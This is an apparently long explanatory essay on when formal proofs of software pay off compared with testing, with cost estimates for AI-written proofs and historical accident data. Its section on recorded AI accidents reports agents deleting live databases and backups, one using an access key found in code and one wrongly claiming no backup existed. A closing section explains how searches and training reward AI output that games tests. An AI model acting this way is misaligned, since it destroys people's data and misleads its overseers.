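The same false size in an archive can trigger both lean-zip bugs. Suppose a failing disk replaces the 64-bit size with random bits. The runtime's memory fault occurs only if the result is one of the 24 largest of 18 quintillion possible values, a chance of about one in 10¹⁸. In practice, it takes an attacker or damage that sets every bit to one. The parser crashes whenever the claimed size exceeds the available memory, as almost every random 64-bit number would. The parser's bug could therefore easily appear by accident, although it is the less serious of the two.

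Many of the CPython bugs probably belong in the same category as the runtime fault. Andrews and Zhang write that ordinary Python code can trigger the 55 serious ones, but this means only that a programmer needs no special tools. They expect bugs in odd places, for example where an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching that dictionary for it, and programmers rarely write such code by accident.

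Old, popular software is bound to give this impression because, as in Adams's data from IBM, most of its remaining faults are rare. Suppose libexpat had read ten billion ordinary files without triggering its memory fault. By the 3/*n* rule, the fault would affect fewer than one file in about three billion. A company that reads a million files a day could expect to wait at least nine years for it, but an attacker would need to send only one file.

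That reasoning works for crashes, which people notice. It is much weaker for a fault that silently changes a number, since that could have happened in many of the ten billion files. It also doesn't apply to a program that an AI has just written, because nobody has used it yet and its common faults are still there. Either a proof or a few thousand tests would find them.

How rarely a fault appears in testing can also be a poor guide to how often users will encounter it. Fuzzers usually work with small inputs because those run faster, so a fault that needs a 40 MB file may escape them for years, even though people open photographs of that size every day. Yang and colleagues note that the strange programs Csmith generates to test compilers are unlike most code, but that engineers who write operating systems or generate code automatically can run into the same bugs quite often. An AI that writes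 C in an unusual style might run into them too.

Timing faults are the most likely to matter when there is no attacker. A coincidence that happens once in a billion operations will happen every day on a busy system, yet engineers struggle to reproduce it in a test. The crash on Monad's test network was a timing fault, and nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone caused it on purpose. Category Labs adds that another blockchain, Sui, stopped completely in May 2026 after violating a property similar to the one Category Labs' engineers had proved. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the proved systems. Such bugs are often timing faults too, so those proofs probably prevented some real accidents.

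Nine of the eleven bugs found in the shim layers could be triggered by ordinary events: a request that arrived in pieces, a server that crashed or fell behind, an operating system error, or a lost or repeated packet. If a network loses one packet in 100,000 and a Chapar server sends 1,000 updates a second, each in its own packet, the bug that hides updates from users would occur about every 100 seconds. All nine bugs were in code that was assumed to be correct in the proofs, and a test that interfered with the network or restarted a server could expose them.

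The deletion job could fail in the same way. Suppose that each night it first fetches a list of customers whose records a court has ordered the company to keep. One night the network is slow, and the job receives only the first half of the list. It then deletes old records of customers in the second half. The proof may explicitly assume that the list is complete. Someone reading it might think to ask what happens when the list is incomplete, but running the job on a bad connection would show them the wrongful deletions.

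## Who has paid for proofs, and what does one cost now?

For most of computing's history, proofs cost so much that few industries paid for them. Those that did mostly proved small pieces of software whose failure could kill people or force a recall. AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, but it has also made tests cheaper, and people still have to write and check the specification. A proof is therefore worth its cost only if the program runs often or does a lot of harm when it fails.

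### How software got by without proofs

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare devised one of the standard methods for proving programs correct in 1969. His later paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) reports that professional programs used to reach customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Any of those errors could in principle bring down the whole system, so researchers had expected unreliability to limit the size of programs. But telephone exchanges came to run on tens of millions of lines of code that engineers updated thousands of times a year. Only about ten of several thousand deaths linked to computers came from software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

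Hoare attributes this to programmers adopting the habits of other engineers. Experienced colleagues reviewed each design before anyone wrote the code. Managers then learned from the tests which teams and methods produced bad work. Hoare thinks this was more valuable than finding the individual bugs, and that the most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of tests and deadlines. An AI model has no such record, and its developer may replace it within months. But one model can write thousands of programs, so a fault in one is a useful warning about the others.

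Debugging also worked better than theory suggested. Hoare observes that a few bugs cause failures immediately, while the rest hardly ever do. In a mature system, a typical new error might not occur again for 5,000 years. If users report a hundred such errors a year, the code contains about half a million of them, and fixing each one as it appears would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth. Hoare concludes that at this stage both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving them alone. His conclusion agrees with Adams's figures from IBM and is a good argument against paying to remove the last faults when nobody is searching for them.

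Programmers also built in more protection than they strictly needed. They checked for conditions that should never arise, ignored implausible messages and restarted systems automatically. In one system, programs that looked for suspicious records and reset them to safe values raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Resetting a record may lose a call, which a telephone exchange can tolerate, but Hoare would not recommend the method for air traffic control.

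Hoare reports that thorough testing made some space software about four times as expensive, and that programmers thought they spent nearly half their time correcting errors. He also credits research on proof with some of the success, because it led to programming languages that prevent many mistakes. He would reserve formal proof for the parts of a system where rare timing faults can go undetected for years and then cost millions.

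The record Hoare describes is reassuring about ordinary software, but the death count comes from a time when computers controlled much less. The count also gives little information about losses less serious than a death.

### Aircraft, trains, chips and cloud services

Civil aviation relies mostly on process and tests. Its main software standard, DO-178C (2011), requires manufacturers to trace each requirement to code and tests. It does not require them to measure a failure rate, and nobody could measure one as low as one failure in a billion hours. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the deletion job removes a record if it is old enough and no court has ordered the company to keep it. The tests would need an old record without an order, an old record with one and a young record without one. A job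 with the leap-year fault would probably pass all three.

DO-333, a supplement to the standard, allows proofs to replace some tests. Airbus had already replaced tests of small pieces of code with proofs for part of the A380's software, as Souyris and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009). Regulators insist on those tests, which are expensive, so the proofs only had to be cheaper than the tests to be worthwhile.

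Engineers went further on Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. They used the B method, which means turning a specification into a program in steps and proving at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one. *Météor* (Behm and colleagues, 1999) reports that nobody found a bug in the proved software in later testing or in service, and that the team did not test its small pieces separately. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, counted 27,800 proofs for 86,000 lines of code in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006). Software found about 92% of the proofs automatically, and the rest took about seven person-months. Those seven months don't include writing and refining the specification, which came to 115,000 lines.

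Intel turned to proof after an expensive accident. In 1994 its Pentium processor sometimes gave slightly wrong answers when dividing, because a table in the chip was missing entries. Intel calculated that the fault affected one random division in nine billion, so a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every 24 days. The estimates differed by a factor of about 400,000 because the companies assumed different operational profiles. Intel's figure implies about 900 divisions a day, whereas IBM assumed 4.2 million, and IBM also thought that the numbers in real spreadsheets triggered the fault much more often than random numbers did.

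In 1994, Intel offered to replace chips that had a fault, at a cost of $475 million. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola and colleagues, 2009) described how Intel later proved correct the part of a new processor that carries out instructions. The work took about 20 person-years, and Intel dropped its usual simulation testing of that part. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof would have cost about $4 million, less than 1% of the cost of the 1994 fault. Proof suits chips well because the maker can rarely repair a chip after selling it.

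Amazon's cloud business mostly uses cheaper methods than formal proof. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, distinguishes verifying code from verifying an abstract design, and Amazon has often verified designs. Its engineers describe a system's design in a formal language, and a computer then explores every state that a small version of the design can reach. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe and colleagues, 2015) reports that this exposed a database fault that took a sequence of 35 steps to appear. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it.

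Amazon's engineers tested new storage software by writing a simple reference program and using property-based testing to compare the two. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt and colleagues, 2021) reports that their methods kept 16 faults from reaching customers. The engineers chose not to attempt a full proof, partly because the software was still changing.

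Amazon paid for proofs of its cryptographic code. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* describes proofs that, within set bounds, several routines never misuse memory and always give the same result as the published algorithm. The code is identical to that in Google's BoringSSL library and very similar to that in OpenSSL, so the work is useful to a large part of the internet.

The expected loss from accidents alone would hardly have justified that work. If a cryptographic library handles ten billion connections a day, fails by chance on one in a trillion and causes a loss of $100 each time, the expected loss is $1 a day. The proof is worth far more against an attacker who can trigger the same fault at will. Cryptography is therefore a poor precedent for paying for proofs to prevent accidents. The railway and the chip are better precedents, because an accidental fault in either could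 do enormous harm.

### What a proof used to cost

seL4, a small operating system kernel, is the usual example of what proofs used to cost. Kleppmann reports that in 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of work for each line of code. At $200,000 per person-year, the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of code.

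For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 60,000 lines for the machine-checked proof of the famous four-colour theorem. The ratio of proof to code varies between programs. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, the proved C compiler, have about eight times as many lines as the compiler. The Dafny language reduces the work by having software search for the proofs, but programmers often still have to supply hints, and few know how.

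The shortage of experts was also an obstacle. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. If 300 of them did nothing else and worked as fast as the seL4 team, they could verify about 130,000 lines of code a year, and a single large program can contain more than that.

### What AI has changed

In *lf-lean* (2026), Theorem Labs had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook from the proof language Rocq into Lean and prove each translation faithful. The models did 97% without help. Staff solved six very hard cases by hand in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that doing the whole job by hand would have taken about 2.75 person-years, or 350 times as much human labour.

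This is close to a best case, because a tool generated every specification from the original text. That would not be possible for a new program that exists only as a customer's request. The two days also exclude the work of building the tool and the cost of running the models.

For larger projects, the amount of text gives a rough idea of that cost. Claude Opus 5.5, which Andrews and Zhang used for CPython, costs $20 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The last column of this table assumes 15 tokens per line and this price for every project, although some used other models.

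| Project | Who wrote the proof | Lines | Cost of writing those lines once with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | 200,000 | $60 |
| Part of CPython | AI | 613,318 | $184 |
| Signal's messaging library | AI | 6.5 million | $1,950 |
| 123 open-source libraries | AI | about 180 million | $54,000 |

The CPython figure from Andrews and Zhang includes Lean copies of the functions as well as 18,898 theorems and lemmas about them. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the figure for Signal.

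These costs are a minimum, because most of the money goes to finding the proof. An AI agent abandons failed attempts and keeps rereading its earlier work. Rereading 200,000 tokens costs about four cents even at the lowest rate Franzen lists, so doing it 10,000 times costs about $400. The agents working on CPython also had to redo work that failed review.

If the agents produce 100 tokens for every one that ends up in the finished proof, the 123 libraries would cost $5.4 million. That is about $44,000 each, or roughly what a specialist earns in two and a half months at the salary assumed above. The 100 is a guess, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. Even at ten times this cost, proving a library would be much cheaper than proving seL4 was.

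The post *please measure verification burden*, on the forum LessWrong, asks people who prove programs with AI to replace such guesses with a published ratio, the cost of proving a program divided by the cost of writing it with minimal quality checks. The post argues that this ratio is still above one, so a proof costs more than the program. That can be true even while both costs fall. Anthropic describes large-scale proof as practical at last, but it sells the model and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Developers can judge the claim better if they know the ratio.

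### The specification still needs people

The new price mostly covers proofs of statements that people have already approved. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a human-guided agent to write the specifications for Signal and autonomous agents to write the proofs. People still have to check the 26,000 lines that the proofs assume, but they don't have to read the 6.5 million lines of proof.

If a specialist can carefully check 200 of those lines a day, reading all 26,000 takes 130 working days and costs about $104,000. The AI could write 50 times the length of the finished proof for about the same amount of money. Some of the lines describe the processor, so later projects can reuse them, but each new program still needs its own specification.

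Engineers at the cryptography company Succinct found the trusted definitions harder to get right than the proofs. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, they report that the AI never tried to cheat and that, when a mistake in the definitions had weakened a theorem, it sometimes proved a stronger result than they had asked for. They recommend writing the definitions by hand and using AI only for the proofs. They found most of the mistakes only after building a tool that made the definitions easier to review, and they wish they had built it sooner.

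A proof also needs maintenance, because a change to the code may make its theorem false. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) explains that engineers cannot submit a change to the company's cryptographic library until all its proofs pass, which takes about half an hour. In 2023, about 16 of 616 submitted changes repaired proofs. That burden is modest, but the library's algorithms are standards that rarely change. A business program whose rules change every month would also need a new specification each time.

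### Tests are getting cheaper too

When AI gets cheaper, tests get cheaper as well as proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than the previous one. That saving applies whether the model is writing a proof, a property-based test or another version of the program. In 2025, an agent built by Maaz and colleagues was already finding valid bugs for about $10 each with an older model.

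Extra versions have become very cheap. One of Anthropic's testers used Opus 5.5 to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team weeks. Writing a second version of a 5,000-line program takes about 75,000 tokens, or $1.50 of output at the rate assumed above. Even 20 rewrites would cost only $30, so a company that could never have afforded a second team can now afford a second version. The versions may still share mistakes, so they are more useful for differential testing than for voting.

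A cheaper price for AI does not reduce the cost of running the tests. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a program's failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* clean tests. If each test costs *c*, the total is

3*c* / *p*.

Suppose one practice night takes a minute on a computer that rents for six cents an hour, so *c* is a tenth of a cent. Running enough tests to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 then costs $30. For one in a million the cost is $3,000, and for one in 100 million it is $300,000. The cost of a proof does not depend on *p*, because a proof covers common and rare inputs alike. If a proof costs $10,000, it is cheaper than testing when the company needs to support a claim of a failure rate below about one in three million.

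Frequent changes favour the proof even more. A company that repeated the $3,000 set of tests after each of 600 changes in a year would spend $1.8 million. Running a half-hour proof check after each change would take 300 hours of computing and cost $18 at the same rate, plus the cost of repairing any proofs that fail. In practice the company would probably run a few quick tests after most changes and accept weaker evidence.

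A company that buys the proof still has to pay for some tests, because the proof does not check its own trusted base.

### When a proof pays for itself

A proof is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it prevents:

cost of proof < uses × failure rate removed × loss per failure.

Suppose a program fails once in a million uses and each failure costs $10,000. Preventing those failures is worth one cent per use. Over 50 million uses that comes to $500,000, which would easily cover the $44,000 guessed above for a library but not the cost of seL4's proof. Over 500,000 uses it comes to $5,000, which is too little for either.

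The left side should also include the cost of the specification. If an engineer takes four days to write and review it, that adds about $3,000, whatever the proof costs.

| Uses over the program's life | Loss prevented | Left to spend on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $500 | nothing |
| 500,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 million | $50,000 | $47,000 |
| 50 million | $500,000 | $497,000 |

Even if the proof were free, the program would have to run 300,000 times to repay the cost of the specification. So as AI makes proofs cheaper, the decision whether to prove a program depends more on how long people take to agree on what it should do.

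This calculation should use the failure rate that remains after ordinary testing. An untested program written by an AI might fail once in 1,000 uses, which would cost $500 million over 50 million uses. But if a few thousand dollars of testing and repairs would reduce the failure rate to one in a million, the proof would prevent only the remaining $500,000 in losses.

Proving the deletion job correct might now be worthwhile even with a backup. With the figures used earlier, a proof would save at most $365 a year, or $3,650 over ten years. The specification is two lines long, so a day of review for $800 might be enough, leaving $2,850 for the proof. But a simple check that compares each record's date with the calendar would prevent the same mistakes for less. Without a backup, a proof would save up to $365,000 a year, and the company could easily afford the check, the tests and the proof.

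Widely shared code has the best chance of justifying the cost of a proof, because one proof covers everyone's uses. But each user may gain too little to pay for it alone. People may also fail to adopt the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this as a separate barrier from cost and missing tools. For example, a company that keeps running the old version of a library gets no protection from a proof of the repaired one.

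The calculation is very different when an AI agent has to prove every action separately, because each proof then covers only one use. If the agent would otherwise make a $10,000 mistake in one action out of a million, a proof is worth at most one cent per action, which buys 500 tokens at Opus 5.5's price. That may be enough to show that a payment stays within a budget, but not for a long search. If the agent would make such a mistake once in 1,000 actions, the limit rises to $10, or half a million tokens.

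## Would proofs have prevented the AI accidents on record?

A proof gate could have stopped most of the recent accidents in which AI agents deleted data, but a permission limit could also have stopped them with much less effort. Among eight faults from 2025 and 2026, only one, in a compiler, is strong evidence for using proof. But the sample is small, and well-known accidents are a poor basis for predicting future ones.

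### Five deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr.AI was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software on request. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then wrongly reported that there was no backup. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demonstration but held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

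Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and real use. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company began separating these uses that weekend. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that in new apps, developers now have to move each change into the production database by hand. Customers can also restore that database to an earlier state, but those on the Core plan have only seven days of history, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

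Four similar accidents followed in 2026. In April, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the production database, then deleted both the database and its backups.

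*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and the backups saved only part of the data. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, and the backup failed too (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

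Masad confirmed the Replit accident. The other four accounts are press reports or blog posts, so some of the details may be wrong.

### Three faults behind one decline in quality

In the best-documented accident, users began complaining in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed three separate faults in the systems that run its models; the models themselves had not changed.

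One fault began sending a few requests to the wrong servers on 5 August. It affected more requests after 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. A separate fault, a wrong setting, put odd characters or broken code into some answers until engineers reversed it on 2 September.

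The remaining fault was in a compiler, which mistranslated a step called approximate top-k. A language model scores every possible next token, and this step quickly picks out the highest-scoring ones. The mistranslation made some models choose poor tokens more often than they should have. FAUN.dev dates the repair to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another.

The drop in Claude's quality looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted its staff took too long to notice the problems. The three overlapping faults took weeks to untangle, even though millions of people were using the service.

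### Four questions about each fault

For each fault, the table lists the rule it broke, whether anyone was likely to have written that rule down beforehand, which ordinary safeguard would have stopped the fault, and what a proof would have added.

| Fault | Rule it broke | Written down beforehand? | Ordinary safeguard | What a proof would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | Yes, as an instruction | No write access during the freeze | Almost nothing |
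| PocketOS | Never delete live data or its backups | Probably | A key that cannot delete, backups under another account | Almost nothing |
| Claude Opus 5 | Delete only test data | Probably | No access to live data, complete backups | Nothing, if it relied on a wrong label |
| 48,000 files | Delete nothing outside the chosen folder | Probably, but perhaps wrongly | Confinement to one folder, a backup | Something, with the right rule |
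| Television season | Never delete finished work | Probably | Read-only access, a backup that someone had tested | Almost nothing |
| Wrong servers | Send each request to the right kind of server | Perhaps | A check when the request arrives | A little |
| Odd characters | Hard to state | No | Staged release with a count of odd characters | Almost nothing |
| Compiler | Keep the meaning of the code | Yes | Comparison with a slow, exact version | A lot |

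A gate that demanded proof of the Replit rule would have saved Lemkin's data, but the rule is so simple that the database can enforce it without a proof, by refusing all changes. Lemkin had already stated the rule, but nothing made the agent obey it. A company that neglects to withdraw a permission is unlikely to have installed a proof gate. The agent's vendor could build in either safeguard for every customer, as Replit did when it separated its databases.

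A gate blocks everything that nobody has shown to be safe, so forgetting a rule causes a delay instead of a disaster. A permission system that allows nothing by default has the same advantage. Both work only if the agent cannot bypass them. At PocketOS, the agent used a key that somebody had left in the code. If that key gave direct access to the database, the deletion would have bypassed a gate on the agent's usual route.

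Whether a proof would have prevented the Claude Opus 5 accident depends on what the specification refers to. It is easy to prove that an agent deletes only from databases labelled "test", but that proof is useless if the live database has the wrong label or the agent supplies the label itself. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* describes a similar problem with an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. To prevent reverse thrust in the air, its software allowed reverse thrust only when sensors detected that the wheels were turning. The aircraft slid on the water without its wheels turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A proof would have confirmed that the software met its specification. Jackson thinks engineers might have caught the mistake if they had written the rule in terms of whether the aircraft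 was on the ground.

The lost files raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer asks an agent to empty C:\work\temp, and the folder contains a junction, "old", that leads to C:\Documents. A natural specification would require every deleted file to have an address beginning with C:\work\temp. But Windows can also reach a thesis in C:\Documents through the address C:\work\temp\old\thesis.docx, which meets the specification. The agent could therefore be proved to meet the specification and still delete every document. The specification has to refer to each file's real location, and someone who knew to write that would probably have avoided the fault anyway. A proof would still help with unusual combinations, such as a junction that leads to another junction, but so would a property-based test that generated folders with junctions in them.

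A proof would add little to the request routing. It could cover rare routes that a test might miss, but a server can also check each request and return any that belongs elsewhere. The odd characters are harder to forbid, because a rule against Chinese characters in answers to English questions would block translations. Counting such characters during a staged release requires no exact rule, and a sudden rise would have been a good warning.

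A proof looks most useful for the compiler. Its specification was clear, many users depended on it, and its mistakes were silent. CompCert's record under random testing is evidence that proof works for compilers. But nobody had proved a compiler correct for this kind of AI hardware, and doing so would be much more work than checking one deletion. Since the step is approximate by design, a specification would also have to state how far its answer may differ from the exact one. Engineers could have compared the step with an exact version on many inputs with much less work, though they might have missed the inputs that triggered the fault.

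This choice of cases makes permission limits look more effective than they are, because five of the eight faults are deletions, which are easy to forbid and notice. Neither a permission limit nor a proof would have helped much with GPT-4o's flattery, and a proof that a Waymo car avoids closed lanes helps little if the car does not recognise the closure.

### MacKenzie's count of deaths

An older study of computer accidents also found that faulty code caused few of them. In 1994, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count every computer-related accidental death worldwide up to the end of 1992. In *Knowing Machines*, he explains that he started with cases that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had collected from readers and printed in a professional newsletter. He read every issue, looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation into each case, and dropped cases in which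 the computer had played a minor part. He kept cases on which he could find little information, but marked the evidence as poor.

He then assigned each accident to its main computer-related cause.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People and computers working together badly | 988 | 92% |
| Physical failure or radio interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% |
| Unclear | 9 | 1% |

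MacKenzie's total is 1,075 deaths. It leaves out an unknown number of cancer patients, in the "tens", who died after an English hospital gave them too little radiation. Staff had been correcting the dose for distance, although the software already did so. MacKenzie stated his result as 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000. A stricter definition of "computer-related" could cut the total to about 100, while unreported cases could roughly double it.

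Hoare's claim that most deaths from software errors happened in cancer treatment relied on MacKenzie, whose table does not support it. Only two of the table's 30 deaths came from a radiation machine, the Therac-25. The other 28 people died in Saudi Arabia in 1991, when a defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because the system's software left out a step in converting the time. Corrected software arrived too late to prevent these deaths. The Therac-25 figure is uncertain, since the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) puts it at more than five.

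Jackson cites the 3% as a sign that engineers may worry too much about code and too little about requirements and ease of use. He makes an exception for security, where faults in the code cause a much larger share of failures.

The 3% figure is shaky, however. Three disasters account for 816 of the deaths: an Iranian airliner shot down by an American warship, a Korean airliner shot down by the Soviets, and a sightseeing flight that crashed in Antarctica. Without them, software's share rises to 12%. If a software error had brought down one more airliner with 300 people on board, software's share of all the deaths would have been 24%. MacKenzie also warns that software errors seldom leave physical traces in the wreckage, so investigators may miss them.

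His categories are debatable too. The National Research Council argues that a failure involving an operator may really be a design flaw. The hospital's software, for example, could have shown the staff that it had already corrected the dose.

The count is also weaker evidence about a proof gate than about proofs of ordinary programs. A proof that the hospital's software was correct would not have helped, because the staff made the mistake. But an AI agent can take over the operator's job as well as the programmer's. One accident in MacKenzie's table killed three people at a Dutch chemical plant, after a typing error led to the wrong chemical being added to a reactor. If an AI had typed the order, a gate could have kept the valve closed until there was a proof that the mixture was safe. The five deletions resemble this accident more than they resemble the Therac-25 accidents, because each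 agent used working software to do the wrong thing. A simple list of forbidden mixtures might have been enough to prevent the reactor accident, just as a permission limit would have been enough to protect the databases.

### Who reports an accident

Better statistics on software failures would answer part of this question, but hardly anyone collects them. Jackson notes that the American road-safety regulator records every fatal car crash, about 40,000 a year, so researchers can find out which designs are dangerous. No agency did the same for software, and many companies withheld even basic facts about the faults in theirs.

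Known accidents are not a random sample. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) observes that computer failures become public only when they interest the public. MacKenzie found good coverage of air crashes and robot accidents but very poor coverage of fatal accidents with ordinary factory machines, which usually killed one person on an employer's premises. In a survey cited by the National Research Council, the regulator had heard of about 1% of more than 1,000 medical device failures. An AI agent that wipes a database and apologises is more likely to make the news than one that puts the wrong tax code on 2,000 invoices, an error the company may never discover.

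A few organisations have begun to count AI accidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells tools that control what agents can reach, so it has an interest in the subject, but 188 cases are enough to show that such accidents are not isolated events. The rate of failure is unknown, because nobody knows how many actions agents took or how many failures went unreported. If agents had taken a billion actions over the same period, for example, 188 failures would be about one in five million.

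Surveys have the same weakness. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI-written code. That would be true if each organisation had made ten such changes, each with a 15% chance of causing an outage, or 1,000 changes, each with a 0.16% chance. The code would be terrible in the first case but might be better than human-written code in the second.

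Selection also makes it hard to learn which safeguards work. The agents in several of the deletions had far more access than they needed, but this doesn't show that permission limits are effective. Imagine 1,000 agents that each attempt one wrongful deletion. If 900 of them have limits that stop 99% of such attempts, there will be nine accidents among those 900 and 100 among the rest, so 92% of the accidents will involve an agent without limits. But we would also see 92% if limits did nothing and only 8% of agents had them. We can't tell these cases apart without counting the agents that caused no accident. The better reason to trust a permission limit is that we know how it works, since the database rejects any deletion the agent isn't permitted to make.

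The same bias affects the case for proof. Nearly every deletion became news because a permission limit or a backup was missing or failed, so each looks easy to prevent by ordinary means. A company with good permissions, tests and backups has fewer accidents, but the ones it still has are those its safeguards could not stop. Proof might be worth more to such a company, but eight faults, mostly from careless set-ups, are too little evidence to tell.

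### From small accidents to large ones

Safety engineers have sometimes tried to predict serious accidents from minor ones. Guastello describes a 1931 rule of thumb that each accidental death comes with about ten injuries that need medical attention, and each injury with about ten near misses. The rule makes sense for falls from ladders, where luck decides whether the same slip causes a bruise or a broken neck, but it makes little sense for lost databases. At ten injuries per death, 188 lost databases would come with about 19 deaths, but few databases could cause a death if an agent deleted them.

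A long list of small accidents with no catastrophe among them does not show that catastrophes are rare. Suppose all 188 of Cyera's cases were minor and were a random sample of AI accidents. By the 3/*n* rule, the share of accidents that are catastrophic could still be as high as 3/188, or 1.6%. If there were 10,000 accidents a year, up to 160 could be catastrophic.

The average loss is just as hard to estimate. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 accidents cost $10,000 each and the other one costs $1 billion. The true average is about $1 million. But a sample of 188 accidents has an 83% chance of including no billion-dollar accident, and its average would then be $10,000, about a hundred times too low. A company that used this figure to decide whether to pay for a proof would get the wrong answer without any reason to suspect it.

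Large accidents may also have different causes from small ones. An agent can harm one startup by deleting its database, but to harm a million companies on the same day, copies of the agent would have to make the same mistake at once, or one agent would have to control something all those companies depend on. The National Research Council argues that automation tends to make failures rarer but more severe, partly because people lose the ability to step in. Its example is a highly automated air traffic system that fails when the aircraft are too close together for controllers to manage by hand.

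Something close to that happened in California in September 2004. A timer in a control centre's communication system reached zero and shut the system down, so controllers could not speak to aircraft over much of the state. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the fault and was already distributing a repair. It had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until then, but they had not. The backup system failed within a minute. Aircraft came too close together at least five times, and only their onboard collision alarms prevented a crash.

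This accident would not appear in a count like MacKenzie's, which includes only deaths. It was still far closer to a catastrophe than any of the five deletions, and its cause was a fault that engineers had already found and knew how to avoid. Trying to prove that the system could run indefinitely would have exposed the problem with the timer before anyone installed the system, and so would a test that ran the clock forward a couple of months.

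MacKenzie's article, as yabrielus (2018) summarises it, ends by warning that the safer people believe a system to be, the worse its accidents can be, because they stop preparing for them. A good safety record therefore depends partly on people's caution. If a company stops testing its backups because it has gone years without losing data, or because it has a proof, its past record no longer describes its risk.

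## Do the mistakes of capable AI stay non-adversarial?

The mistakes of capable AI do not always stay non-adversarial. When an AI keeps trying until its work passes the tests, or its developer has trained it to pass them, the remaining faults are the ones the tests miss. These are the kind of faults an attacker would choose, even though nobody intended them. A formal proof prevents an AI from exploiting untested inputs, but the AI can still exploit a weak specification.

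### What survives a search

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 candidate versions of a program, and the company's tests pass every correct version and 1% of the wrong ones. If 90% of the candidates are right, 900 correct versions and one wrong version pass, so a version that passes is almost certainly correct. If only 1% are right, the same tests pass 10 correct versions and about 10 of the 990 wrong ones, so about half the versions that pass are wrong.

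If a share *r* of candidates is right and a share *m* of the wrong ones passes, the share of passes that are wrong is

(1 − *r*)*m* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*).

The result is the same if the AI stops at its first pass instead of writing all 1,000 versions.

The search discards versions with obvious faults and keeps those with hidden ones, so the wrong versions that pass are not typical wrong programs. A version that swaps day and month fails within a few practice nights, but a version with the leap-year fault passes every time if the test never generates a record from 29 February.

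The harm this does depends on where the tests come from. If the company draws new practice nights from real use for each candidate, the faults that survive are mostly rare in real use too. If every candidate faces the same 30,000 nights, a fault that never appears on those nights will survive, even if it is common on others. At the extreme, a program could store the right answers for all 30,000 and fail on every real night. No programmer would write that by accident, but a search that rewards only passing doesn't rule it out.

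Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, repeats this kind of search on an enormous scale. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that this training can lead models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward, a problem known as reward hacking. Such training raises *m* in the formula.

| Wrong versions that pass the tests | Passes that are wrong if 90% of candidates are right | Passes that are wrong if 1% are right |
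|---|---|---|
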